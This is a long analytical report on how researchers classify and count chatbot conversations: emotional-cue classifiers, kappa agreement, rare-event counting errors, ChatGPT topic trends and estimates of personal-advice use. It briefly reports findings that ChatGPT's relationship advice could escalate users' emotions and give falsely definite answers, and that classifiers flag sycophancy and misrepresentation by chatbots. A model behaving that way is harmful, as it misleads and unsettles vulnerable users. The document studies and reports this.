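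For its study of emotional uses, Anthropic defined its own categories rather than relying on Clio's groups. The *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) has sections on the reasons for these categories and on manual validation. Some human reading seems hard to avoid. Chatterji and colleagues note that in an earlier study, Anthropic checked Clio by hand on 100 conversations flagged for review and 100 random ones.

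### Classifiers for emotional cues

To search conversations systematically for affective cues, Phang and colleagues built EmoClassifiersV1, a set of 25 classifiers in two tiers. The five in the upper tier apply to a whole conversation and look for signs of:

- loneliness
- vulnerability
- problematic use
- low or wavering self-esteem
- dependence on the chatbot

The lower tier has 20 narrower classifiers. Twelve apply to the user's messages and detect things such as affectionate language or a request for support. Six apply to the chatbot's messages and cover behaviour such as mirroring. Two apply to a user message and its reply taken together.

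One of the six detects pet names. Its prompt contains a snippet of conversation with the last message marked, and the model must answer yes, no or unsure on whether the chatbot uses a name like "honey" or "sweetie" in that message. In the sample snippet, the user calls ChatGPT their best friend and the chatbot replies "Neat!". The model must judge only that reply, so the user's affection shouldn't count.

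A narrow classifier runs only if at least one of the broad ones linked to it returns a "yes". Otherwise the system records a "no" without checking. This saves a lot of computing, since most conversations contain little emotion. The team ran about 36 million classifications on just over 3 million conversations, or roughly 12 per conversation instead of 25.

The shortcut also means that when the broad classifiers miss a conversation, the narrow ones miss every cue in it. If the broad classifiers catch 80% of the relevant conversations and a narrow one catches 90% of the cues in those, together they find only 72%. The misses probably aren't random. A cheerful user whom the chatbot calls "honey" may show no loneliness, vulnerability or dependence, so the pet-name classifier never runs. The narrow classifiers' rates therefore describe emotional cues only in conversations that already looked troubled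 or intimate.

Phang and colleagues validated each classifier on a small set of internal examples and found that the results correlate with users' survey responses. They present the labels as descriptive statistics and expect some conversations to be mislabeled. They also published the prompts, so anyone can run the same classifiers on other logs, though the team used them only on English conversations.

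### Scores from 0 to 10

Moore and colleagues studied the logs of 19 users who had all had delusional conversations. Five members of the team first read samples of every log and three logs in full, and proposed 53 codes for labelling messages. Over three rounds, they labelled messages by hand, compared the results with a model's and rewrote the definitions, which reduced the list to 28 codes. The codes cover sycophancy, delusional content, romantic or friendly attachment, mental health, and talk of harming oneself or others. Each has a written definition with up to 12 examples of messages that do and don't fit.

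For each code, Google's gemini-3-flash-preview received one message, the three messages before it and the code's definition. It had to return an explanation, then supporting quotations from the message, then a score from 0 (clearly absent) to 10 (unmistakable). Because the score comes last, it can depend on the explanation and quotations already written.

The team counted a code as present if its score reached a cut-off, which was 7 for most codes and 9 for codes about harm and a few others. A higher cut-off produces fewer false alarms but misses more real cases. This trade-off seems right for an accusation as serious as "the chatbot encouraged suicide", but the resulting counts are more likely to be too low.

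ChatGPT stores a conversation as a branching tree, with a new branch each time a user edits an old message or asks for a new reply. Moore and colleagues had to pick one branch per conversation, so their labels leave out replies that users rejected. Those replies might have been interesting in a study of why people keep talking.

### Checking the labels against people

Two people can agree on most labels and still disagree about which messages are emotional. Suppose they label the same 100 messages and each marks five as emotional, but only one message is marked by both. They agree that 91 others are not emotional, so their labels match on 92 of the 100 messages, even though they disagree on eight of the nine that at least one of them marked as emotional.

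Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. If each person marked 5% of messages at random, both would say yes 0.05 × 0.05 of the time and both would say no 0.95 × 0.95 of the time, which adds up to 0.905. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.92 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} = 0.16$$

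A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa is a version for three or more raters. Under a convention from 1977, values above 0.81 are "almost perfect". *When Less Is More* (2026) applies this convention to a classifier of work-related queries. Values from 0.61 to 0.80 are usually called "substantial" and those from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate". A classifier with "substantial" agreement can still be useless for counting something rare.

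Moore and colleagues tested their tool on 560 messages. For each code they took ten messages that the model had flagged and ten random ones, and three members of the team labelled each message without seeing the model's answer. The counts were:

| | Human majority: yes | Human majority: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 183 | 116 | 299 |
| Model: no | 8 | 253 | 261 |
| Total | 191 | 369 | 560 |

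The model agreed with the majority of human raters on 436 of 560 messages, or 77.9%. Chance would give 48.9% agreement ((299 × 191 + 261 × 369) / 560²), so kappa is 0.566. Kappa among the human raters was 0.613. By this measure the model did almost as well as the people, and much of the disagreement comes from codes that are hard to apply.

Kappa doesn't show the direction of the errors. The model raised 116 flags that the human majority rejected and missed only 8 messages that the majority flagged. Errors in both directions would partly cancel in a total, but these nearly all go one way, so they inflate it. The 280 random messages show the effect best, because nobody picked them for being flagged. The model flagged 49 of them and the human majority flagged 25. The majority agreed with only 19 of the model's flags. On average over the 28 codes, the tool therefore seems to report about twice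 as many cases as people would, but ten random messages per code are too few to correct the rate for any single code.

Agreement on some codes was far below the average. For whether the chatbot misrepresents its own abilities, kappa was 0.08 between the model and humans, which is close to guessing, and only 0.45 even among the humans. Moore and colleagues recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or to find messages for people to read. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), which tested chatbots with messages about suicidal thoughts, was stricter and analysed only labels with a kappa above 0.60. It dropped the label for whether the chatbot had accepted the user's wish to talk to nobody else, which had a kappa of only 0.28 between the model and a human coder. Such low agreement is discouraging because this label concerns one of the main fears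 about emotional reliance.

OpenAI couldn't check its labels on ChatGPT messages without someone reading them, so Chatterji's team tested the model on public WildChat conversations and found that its labels correlate highly with human ones. According to the Thoughtful Technologist review, the check covered 149 conversations, and agreement among the human labellers (kappa) was 0.46 for topic and 0.13 for whether the user was satisfied. If people can't agree on which users were satisfied, there is little basis for judging whether the model's labels are right, so OpenAI's finding that good interactions outnumber bad ones by more than four to one is somewhat doubtful.

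The check is also weak for personal topics. If relationships and personal reflection were as common in WildChat as in ChatGPT, about three of the 149 conversations would concern them. They may be rarer, since another paper titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, on Kiran Garimella's website, found that WildChat overstates programming four- to sevenfold compared with a broader sample. The check is therefore some evidence of how well the model recognises conversations about work and writing, but very little evidence of how well it recognises personal ones.

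Other studies help show which labels are easy to assign. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), two people and a model sorted the same 100 requests for advice, first into 7 topics and then into 25. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* tried to label whether the chatbot had completed the user's task.

| Study | Label | Kappa among humans | Kappa of model with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Less Is More* | Work-related, in three grades | 0.87 | 0.82 |
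| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | Work, coursework or personal | one rater only | 0.82 |
| *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* | 7 topics | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* | 25 topics | 0.70 | 0.55 and 0.57 |
| Moore and colleagues | 28 codes for delusional chats | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| *Adopt ≠ Adapt* | Task completed, partly or not | 0.25 | 0.29 and 0.12 |

Where the table gives two figures for the model, each is its agreement with one of the two people. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since kappa depends on how common each label is in the test sample. Still, it makes sense that work is easy to recognise, and that agreement drops as the list of topics gets longer. The name of the "completion" classifier in the last row may be misleading. When the two raters in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* looked into the disagreements, they concluded that it was mostly detecting whether the request was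 concrete enough for any reply to complete it, which a message that just says "Hi" is not.

A higher kappa can also reflect an easier comparison. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.605 when it treats the model as a third rater alongside two people, and 0.743 when it compares the same model with the human consensus. Forming a consensus removes individual raters' mistakes, so a model can score higher against the consensus than as a third rater.

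### Why rare things are hard to count

Suicidal messages, delusions and heavy emotional reliance are all rare in ordinary use, so even an accurate classifier gives misleading totals for them. If 1,500 of a million conversations (0.15%) show signs of suicidal planning, a classifier that flags 90% of the real cases (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99.5% of the others (its specificity) would flag 1,350 real cases and about 4,990 false ones. Its total would be more than four times the true number, and most of the classifiers above are unlikely to be this accurate.

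The classifier flags 1,350 of the 1,500 real cases. It also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 998,500 conversations, or about 4,990. Only 21% of its roughly 6,340 flags are therefore correct. The flagged share is 0.63%, about four times the true rate of 0.15%.

In principle, anyone who knows the two error rates can work backwards. If $r$ is the reported rate, the true rate is

$$p = \frac{r + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

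With the numbers above, this correctly gives 0.15%. But a small change in specificity changes the answer a lot. If the specificity were 99.4%, the same 0.63% would imply a true rate of 0.04%, and if it were 99.6%, the true rate would be 0.26%. A few hundred test messages are too few to measure specificity that precisely. Even if staff read 1,000 harmless conversations and found that five had been falsely flagged, the specificity could plausibly be between 98.8% and 99.8%.

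This affects estimates of change over time less than estimates of the rate itself. If the reported rate doubles while the classifier and the mix of conversations stay the same, the true rate has probably risen too. But the mix rarely stays the same for long, because OpenAI keeps changing the product and new kinds of users keep joining.

The more reliable remedy is for people to read the messages the classifier flags. Two members of Moore's team read every message that their tool had marked as expressing a user's suicidal or violent thoughts. They upheld 69 of 81 suicidal flags (85.2%) and 82 of 133 violent ones (61.7%), and used only those in their results. The violent flags were wrong more often, perhaps because people say things like "I could kill him" without meaning them. Both percentages are much higher than the 21% in the example, partly because suicidal thoughts are far more common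 among the study's 19 people in crisis than among ChatGPT users in general.

This kind of review doesn't find cases that were never flagged. The team did not read the rest of the 391,562 messages for suicidal thoughts, so 69 is a minimum. The review also requires people to read users' messages, which automatic classification was meant to avoid, and the flagged messages are the ones users would least like a stranger to read.

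Long conversations make this worse under the any-message rule, by which one flagged message flags the whole conversation. With a false-positive rate of 1% per message and independent errors, the chance that a harmless conversation of 50 messages gets at least one flag is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} = 0.395$$

So 40% of them would count as positive. For that to fall to 1%, the classifier could make only one mistake in about 5,000 messages.

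In practice, errors aren't independent, which makes the problem somewhat smaller. A classifier that mistakes one line of a novel for a confession will tend to make the same mistake about the next line, so the false flags fall in fewer conversations. The classifier in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* labelled whether paid survey-takers had used ChatGPT for the task in front of them, and it matched a human coder on 94.2% of single exchanges. When a task counted as positive if any of its exchanges did, agreement fell to 87.0% and kappa fell from 0.844 to 0.715. Tasks averaged 3.6 exchanges, so agreement would have fallen to roughly 81% if every error had been independent and had changed the label of its task.

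Phang and colleagues used the any-message rule in their month-long trial. For their much larger study of ordinary ChatGPT use, they gave the model each whole conversation and got one answer per classifier, so the arithmetic above doesn't apply. But the model then has to find one telling sentence in a long transcript, so it may well miss more.

### What a label can't show

A sentence like "I will find a way to kill them" can come from a crime novel, a game or someone who means it. Moore and colleagues revised their tool many times to separate role play from sincere statements, but it still makes mistakes. One user they studied began by having the chatbot write fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. There may have been no single message at which the role play stopped, and a classifier with three earlier messages as context could not have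 detected the change.

Euphemism causes the opposite error, in which classifiers miss relevant messages. Moore and colleagues point out that people mention suicide indirectly in many ways, and a classifier may not flag someone who writes that they just want to sleep for a long time. People who are ashamed, or who have learned that certain words bring up a crisis-line message, have a reason to write this way, so classifiers may do worst with the users who hide the most.

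The labels also can't capture what happens after a conversation ends. OpenAI's satisfaction classifier depends on the user's next message, so it can't assess a reply that gets no response. A woman who asks whether to leave her husband, reads the reply and closes the app might have been reassured, offended or already preparing to leave. Follow-up interviews could find out which, and Moore's team has done some with its own users, but Chatterji's team couldn't contact users because it worked with messages stripped of identifying details.

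## What people ask chatbots to do

People now ask ChatGPT for practical advice more often than for anything else. In September 2026, OpenAI's classifier put 28.1% of messages under Practical Guidance, which covers how-to questions, tutoring, brainstorming, and health and fitness. Writing, the largest category in mid-2024, had dropped to 21.4%. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports both figures, using OpenAI's October release of Signals. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) puts Seeking Information at about one message in five. Requests to make or analyse images and other media accounted for 8.8%, and Technical Help (programming, maths and data analysis) for 4.6%. The remaining sixth or so consists of self-expression and messages that fit no other category.

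Practical Guidance differs from Seeking Information in that the answer should depend on who is asking. In an example from Chatterji and colleagues, a runner who asks for the Boston Marathon qualifying times by age and gender is seeking information, since everyone should get the same answer. If she asks for a training plan that suits her goals and current fitness, she is asking for practical guidance, and the quality of the answer depends on what she has told ChatGPT about herself.

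In September, 32.2% of messages were about work. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about a quarter of messages on the Free plan were work-related, compared with 42.4% on Go, a paid plan. Signals excludes company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so these figures understate how much people use OpenAI's products for work.

### How the mix has changed since 2024

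The usual baseline is the 2025 paper by Chatterji and colleagues, which covers May 2024 to June 2025. Three categories, Practical Guidance, Writing and Seeking Information, made up about 77% of messages. Tutoring or teaching accounted for 10.2% of all messages, general how-to advice for 8.5% and programming for 4.2%. About two-thirds of Writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or summarise text that the user supplied rather than write new text.

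The table puts the paper's figures next to the newest ones from Signals.

| Share of messages | Paper, mid-2024 | Paper, mid-2025 | Signals, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical Guidance | 29% | 29% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% | 21.4% |
| Seeking Information | 14% | 24% | about 20% |
| Technical Help | 12% | 5% | 4.6% |
| Multimedia | 2% | 7% | 8.8% |
| Related to work | 47% | 27% | 32.2% |

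The last column shows work use recovering and lookups falling since 2025, probably because the sampling changed rather than because people use ChatGPT differently. Long conversations count for more in Signals than they did in the paper. Someone who looks up a fact may stop after one question, while someone drafting a report may send thirty messages. If that is typical, the paper's method gave too much weight to lookups and too little to work.

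The restated figures for 2024 fit this explanation. Signals puts the work share at 51.6% in July 2024, while the paper has 47% for June 2024. OpenAI also raised the monthly sample from 300,000 messages to a million for the latest release, but that can't account for the gap, because random error with 300,000 messages is already below 0.2 percentage points.

It is therefore hard to say how much the work share has changed since mid-2025. If the two series also differed by five points in June 2025, the work share on the new basis was about 32% then and has barely moved since. But Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) described a steady decline from July 2024 through December 2025 in the first Signals release. Either the gap between the series has varied, or the work share has recovered a little in 2026.

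In Signals, Writing fell from 34.1% to 21.4% between July 2024 and September 2026, Technical Help fell from 13.5% to 4.6%, and Multimedia rose from 2.0% to 8.8%. The rise in Practical Guidance, from 26.1% to 28.1%, is less convincing because July is in the summer holidays and September is in term time. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which follows a large panel of American ChatGPT users, found that questions about schoolwork climb in late August and fade in the summer. Tutoring makes up about a third of Practical Guidance, so the school calendar might explain the whole increase.

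Messages of one kind can also grow in number while their share of the total falls. On consumer plans, work messages more than tripled, from about 213 million a day in June 2024 to 716 million a year later, while other messages grew eightfold, from 238 million to 1.9 billion. Technical Help messages roughly doubled between July 2024 and July 2025, but their share fell by more than half.

Some of the changes have more to do with OpenAI's products than with what people want from AI. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers moved to coding agents and other software that connects directly to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) says that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. The growth in images also follows product launches. Multimedia requests spiked in April 2025, when ChatGPT gained new image tools, and then stayed above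 their earlier level. After OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, multimedia requests reached 7.8% of messages worldwide and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

What people do with ChatGPT at work may be changing too. In the 2025 paper, 40% of work messages were about writing. Under the US government's list of work activities, the most common in that paper was documenting or recording information (18.4%), followed by making decisions and solving problems (14.9%). *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that decisions come first in the latest American data, with 21.6%. The earlier figures are worldwide, so part of the difference may come from comparing different countries. A more reliable sign of change is that advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% of American work messages within a year.

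### Why existing users account for most of the shift

The non-work share of ChatGPT messages rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Chatterji and colleagues grouped users by when they signed up to see whether the rise came from new users or from a change in what existing users asked about. Later groups sent a higher share of non-work messages, but the share also rose within every group. Among people who had joined by the end of June 2024, it stayed very close to the share for all users.

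New users could have produced this shift alone only if they used ChatGPT for work far less than earlier users did. Suppose new users sent half of all messages in June 2025 and the non-work share of earlier users' messages had stayed at 53%. Then 93% of the new users' messages would have had to be unrelated to work for the overall non-work share to reach 73%.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a sample of accounts created between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start, and they had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. The doubling is weaker evidence than it seems that people find more uses for ChatGPT as they get used to it, because the count includes every kind of task a person has ever tried and so can never go down.

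A group's work share can fall even if nobody in it does less work with AI. When an employer buys company accounts, its staff may move their work questions there, leaving only their private questions in the sample. Axios notes that people who used personal accounts for work often persuaded their companies to buy the business version. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the decline this shift explains, but it can't explain the eightfold growth in non-work messages.

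### Asking, doing and expressing

Chatterji's team also classified messages by what the user wanted back:

- Asking means seeking information or advice, as in "What should I look for when choosing a health plan during open enrollment?"
- Doing means wanting ChatGPT to produce something, as in "Rewrite this email to make it more formal".
- Expressing means wanting neither, as when someone writes "I finally handed in my notice today".

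The same topic can involve more than one of these. A footballer with a torn ligament who wants to know how to recover is asking, but if he wants a recovery plan he can print, he is requesting a task. Both messages would count as Practical Guidance.

Two different sets of figures for this scheme are in circulation, and both come from the same paper.

| | Asking | Doing | Expressing |
|---|---|---|---|
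| July 2024 | about 46% | about 46% | just under 8% |
| Average, May 2024 to June 2025 | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| Late June 2025 | 51.6% | 34.6% | 13.8% |

The paper's introduction gives the average, while its discussion of trends gives the figures for late June. One Search Engine Journal article uses the average, and another uses the late-June figures. The late-June figures better show what people were doing in mid-2025, because the average includes months when requests for tasks were much more common. But the average is the right figure to compare with the shares for tutoring and programming, which cover the same period as the average.

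The pattern is different at work, where 56% of messages asked ChatGPT to do something and 35% sought information or advice. Nearly 35% of all work messages asked it to do a writing task.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that AI was moving "from asking to doing", which would reverse the trend in the paper. The announcement's main evidence is that people are more than twice as likely to request a task at work as outside it. This comparison doesn't show whether either kind of use has changed over time. The paper had already found a large gap between work and non-work use in 2025, when Doing was shrinking relative to Asking. Outside work, Asking was still the largest category in the 2026 data.

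### Differences by age and first name

ChatGPT's users are getting older, although young adults still send the most messages. The share of messages from people aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% in July 2024 to 30.6% in September 2026, while the share from people aged 65 and over rose from 0.9% to 2.7%. In France and Czechia, the share from people over 35 grew by more than ten percentage points in a year.

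In the 2025 paper, the share of messages related to work also rose with age, from about 23% among users under 26, until it dropped to 16% among people aged 66 or over, many of whom have presumably retired. Most users are of working age, so the ageing of the user base should have raised the work share. Instead, the share fell both overall and in every age group, which is further evidence that people changed how they use the product.

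These figures cover only users who gave their age, and nobody checks what they enter. A 16-year-old who claims to be 19 counts as a young adult, so some of the messages attributed to the youngest group probably come from children.

OpenAI infers users' gender from their first names. In the first few months after launch, about 80% of active users whose names the researchers could classify had typically masculine names, but by June 2025 slightly more than half had typically feminine names. The share of messages from users with typically feminine names rose from 42.2% in July 2024 to 51.8% in September 2026. In the 2025 paper, these users were more likely to ask for writing help and practical guidance, while users with typically masculine names were more likely to ask for technical help, information and images.

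A first name is a rough guide to gender, and it works better in some countries than in others. The 2025 paper used a worldwide dictionary of names along with lists from the United States, Brazil and elsewhere in Latin America, and left ambiguous or unlisted names out of its comparison. Signals now uses a name only if at least 95% of the people with it are of one gender, so someone called Robin or Kim may not appear in the results. The differences in topic between men and women also aren't adjusted for their jobs. If more of the men in the sample are programmers, that alone could produce much of the gap in technical help.

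### What other samples find

The Rutgers panel provides an outside check on OpenAI's findings. Between July 2025 and June 2026, 65,689 American adults shared 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations with Rutgers researchers. That averages about one conversation per person per week, so the panel probably includes many more light users than the donated histories described earlier. A language model classified each conversation's main subject, from a list of 28, using only the user's messages.

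Health came first, with 10.2% of conversations, ahead of both work and making images. Health has a smaller share under OpenAI's categories. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the 2025 paper, puts Practical Guidance at 28.3% of messages over the whole period. That category includes tutoring and how-to advice. Without them, health and creative brainstorming together make up 9.6% of all messages.

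The difference is probably mainly because Rutgers University sorts conversations by subject, while OpenAI labels them largely by task, so a request to shorten a letter to a cardiologist would probably count as writing under OpenAI's labels. Even on the same panel, the health share depends on the question given to the classifier. It rose to 22% when Rutgers had the classifier judge whether each conversation was about health at all, including emotional support.

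Unlike a sample of messages, the panel also shows how many people raise a subject. Politics, government and law came up in only 7.8% of conversations, but 47% of people had at least one such conversation. Slightly more than half of these conversations were about the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. Work is most common in mid-morning, at roughly a ninth of conversations, while health reaches about an eighth shortly before dawn.

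In The Washington Post's analysis of shared links, more than one in ten of the chats sorted by topic were abstract discussions. OpenAI's list has no such category, so a long argument about free will might end up under information, tutoring, chitchat or "other", depending on which message was sampled. Shared links also underrepresent routine requests, and the Post kept only chats in English, although more than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in another language. The Post's figure is good evidence that people have such discussions, but it reveals little about how common they are among all users.

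An even less representative source can produce a very different ranking. Chatterji and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Zao-Sanders that named therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. Zao-Sanders collected examples by hand from Reddit, Quora and online articles, where people are much more likely to post about a chatbot helping them through a divorce than about using one to convert ounces to grams. In OpenAI's sample, relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages.

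### How Claude and Copilot differ

Claude differs most obviously from ChatGPT in how much people use it for programming. Programming made up 33% of work-related Claude conversations in Handa and colleagues (2025), one of the usage studies Anthropic publishes as the Economic Index. Chatterji and colleagues contrast this with the 4.2% of ChatGPT messages that were about programming, which makes the gap look almost eightfold.

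That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the Claude figure covers only conversations that might involve a job, while the ChatGPT figure covers all messages, including those about recipes and homework. The closest ChatGPT equivalent is the share of work messages that were about technical help, which was just over 10% in July 2025. Technical help also includes maths and data analysis, so the share for programming alone must be lower. Claude's share is therefore still at least three times as high, though the Claude study counts conversations and the ChatGPT study counts messages.

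Chatterji and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the two products having different kinds of users. This is plausible, because Claude has a strong reputation among programmers and had far fewer users. By one estimate they cite, ChatGPT was getting more than ten times as many visitors as either Claude or Copilot in April 2025. A few hundred thousand programmers would therefore change Claude's percentages much more than ChatGPT's.

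The product probably matters more for Microsoft's Copilot, because the version studied in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* comes with a search engine and about half of its requests were simple lookups. The same person might ask Bing for a pharmacy's opening hours, use Claude to debug a program and ask ChatGPT whether to take a new job, so a study of any one of these products would give a misleading picture of how that person uses AI.

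## Requests for advice and disclosure of private matters

Estimates of how often people take personal matters to a chatbot range from about 2% to 15%, mostly because the studies count different things. All of the figures could be roughly right.

Chatterji and colleagues put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, the lowest figure. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that people sought personal guidance in about 6% of Claude conversations. In about 10% of the chats in The Washington Post's collection of shared links, people discussed their emotions, role-played or looked for social contact, according to Slashdot. The internal OpenAI document puts life advice at 15% of ChatGPT conversations, the highest figure.

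According to an internal OpenAI document, 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice. An OpenAI employee gave the document to The New York Times, and Kashmir Hill reported on it on 29 November 2026. Faisal (2026) summarises the article in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*. Nearly half of the life-advice conversations concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. OpenAI's model behaviour team had also reviewed ChatGPT's relationship advice and warned that it could escalate a user's emotions, start analysing without enough context, and give definite answers to questions that have none, such as "Will he love me again?" OpenAI told the Times that it is working with mental-health experts on a test of how new versions handle such questions. The company hasn't published the 15% figure, and Faisal doesn't define life advice or give the sample's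 size or date.

| Source | Figure | What counts | Unit | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | 1.9% | Main topic is relationships or personal reflection | ChatGPT messages | May 2024 to June 2025 |
| Anthropic | about 6% | User asks what they in particular should do in their own life | Claude conversations | March and April 2026 |
| The Washington Post | about 10% | Emotions, role-play or social contact | Shared ChatGPT conversations | June 2024 to August 2025 |
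| Internal OpenAI document | about 15% | Life advice, undefined | ChatGPT conversations | Unknown |

### Five ways to count one break-up text

Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT to help her write a text breaking up with Daniel, whom she has dated for three years. She asks for a shorter version, then a kinder one, then one that doesn't mention his mother. She asks whether she is making a mistake and whether he will hate her. Then she asks how to take her name off their lease, and finishes with "thanks".

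OpenAI's topic classifier gives each message one of 24 labels. The first four messages would most likely be labelled Writing, because she wants help drafting and editing a text. Only the two questions about the mistake and about Daniel's feelings are likely to count as relationships and personal reflection. Chatterji and colleagues sampled one message per conversation, so this conversation had about a 2 in 8 chance of being counted in the 1.9% of messages they report for that category.

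Other studies would treat the same conversation differently:

| Study | Rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | One topic for one randomly chosen message | Relationships, 2 times in 8 |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | OpenAI's topics, one per conversation, judged from the first five exchanges | Writing |
| Anthropic | Does she ask what she should do in her own life? | Yes, but only because she asked about making a mistake |
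| Sehgal and colleagues | Does the conversation involve an interpersonal problem? | Yes, since the prompt lists break-ups |
| Sehgal and colleagues | How much does she disclose, from 1 to 5? | 4, the level for relationship problems |

OpenAI's 1.9% isn't meant to include advice about jobs, money or health, so it should be compared with only the interpersonal part of the 15%, which is about 7% of conversations. The two figures match if, in an average conversation of that kind, 27% of the user's messages carry the relationships label (0.27 × 7% = 1.9%). In the invented conversation, the share is 25%. OpenAI could therefore have got both figures from very similar behaviour, though this doesn't prove that they agree.

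*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) applied OpenAI's topic prompt to 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australian internet addresses. Conversations about relationships and personal reflection averaged 2.96 turns, compared with 1.35 for translation and 1.08 for creating an image. If such conversations also run longer than most in ChatGPT itself, counting every message equally would raise the 1.9% somewhat.

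The date probably raises the figure as well. Axios reported that the personal share of ChatGPT use was still rising at the end of 2025, six months after the sample behind the 1.9% ends. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first three active months of 449 donors with their last three, typically 20 months apart. The share of conversations in which donors mainly expressed themselves rose by 13.7 percentage points, and it rose for 81% of donors. That label is broad, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but a rise among so many of the same people is hard to explain by new users joining.

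The sample can matter a lot even when the prompt stays the same. Ma and colleagues classified 16.7% of WildChat's Australian conversations as Self-Expression, compared with 7.5% in OpenAI's own data. The Australian share rose from under 10% in most of 2024 to 60% in June 2025, which they interpret as people turning to ChatGPT for more personal and reflective talk. That seems doubtful, because the category also includes greetings and role-play, and such a steep rise in six months looks more like a change in who was using a free chatbot. Persian accounts for 11.3% of these conversations, which also raises doubts about how many of the users were in Australia.

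### Why Claude's figure is lower than ChatGPT's

Anthropic's 6% and the internal OpenAI document's 15% are both shares of conversations, so the unit doesn't explain the gap. Anthropic sampled a million claude.ai conversations and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier then picked out the 37,657 (5.9%) in which people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives. It excluded requests for facts or general opinions, so a question about how couples usually split the rent would not count, though OpenAI may well call that life advice. Filtering for unique users probably also keeps someone who asks about the same boyfriend every night from being counted repeatedly.

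The gap is much wider for relationships alone. They made up 12% of Anthropic's guidance conversations, or 0.7% of its whole sample, compared with about 7% for ChatGPT. Differences in categories must again explain some of this. Anthropic sorted each conversation by its most prominent topic and had a separate category for parenting, so a quarrel with a boss might count as career advice at Anthropic and as an interpersonal problem at OpenAI. But the gap is tenfold, so it seems likely that people also ask ChatGPT about their relationships more often, possibly because Claude's users include many more programmers.

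Some press reports have confused what these figures measure. Faisal describes Anthropic's figure as the share of users who sought guidance, based on a review of 1.5 million interactions from December 2025. That doesn't match Anthropic's description of the study. The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* gives OpenAI's 1.9% as a share of conversations, but it is a share of messages.

The Post's 10% is the hardest figure to compare with the others. It includes role-play, which may not be personal, and it could leave out a calm request for advice about a marriage. It also comes from chats that people chose to share, which may not be typical.

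### Is therapy the leading use?

Zao-Sanders' 2025 ranking, compiled from forum posts and online articles, put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues were surely right to criticize this method in a footnote, where they wrote that it had "likely resulted in an unrepresentative distribution of use cases".

The ranking is wrong on any reasonable reading, but the 1.9% figure exaggerates the error because personal advice is a much bigger use of ChatGPT than that figure suggests. OpenAI classifies a lot of what a forum user might call therapy, such as working out what to say to an ex, as Writing or Practical Guidance. If all interpersonal advice counted as therapy, it would make up about 7% of conversations, which is still less than tutoring's 10.2% of messages. Therapy would pass tutoring only if it included every kind of life advice, and at 15% it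 would probably still trail searches for specific facts, the most common of OpenAI's 24 topics.

### What people want guidance about

Most of the personal guidance that people ask Claude for concerns practical matters.

| Topic | Share of 37,657 guidance conversations | Share of all sampled conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Health and wellness | 27% | 1.6% |
| Professional and career | 26% | 1.5% |
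| Relationships | 12% | 0.7% |
| Personal finance | 11% | 0.6% |
| Everything else | 24% | 1.4% |

"Everything else" includes law, parenting, personal development, ethics and spirituality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned the labels, and Anthropic's staff checked a small number by hand, using conversations that users had submitted as feedback. People who send feedback may have had unusually good or bad conversations, so the check is weaker evidence of how accurate the labels are for ordinary ones.

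Other researchers have also found that health is a prominent topic. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used an algorithm to group donated ChatGPT conversations by similarity, without preset categories. Health and wellness was the largest group in India (8.0% of conversations) and Brazil (9.2%). Self-reflection and emotional conversations formed a top-five group only in Brazil, at 5.5%.

Some people asked Claude about serious matters, including medication doses, infant care, routes to immigration and credit card debt. In 22% of the guidance conversations, users mentioned that they had also sought support from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. This figure is a minimum, because people don't normally list everyone they have spoken to before asking a question, and those who mentioned no other support may still have had someone else to ask.

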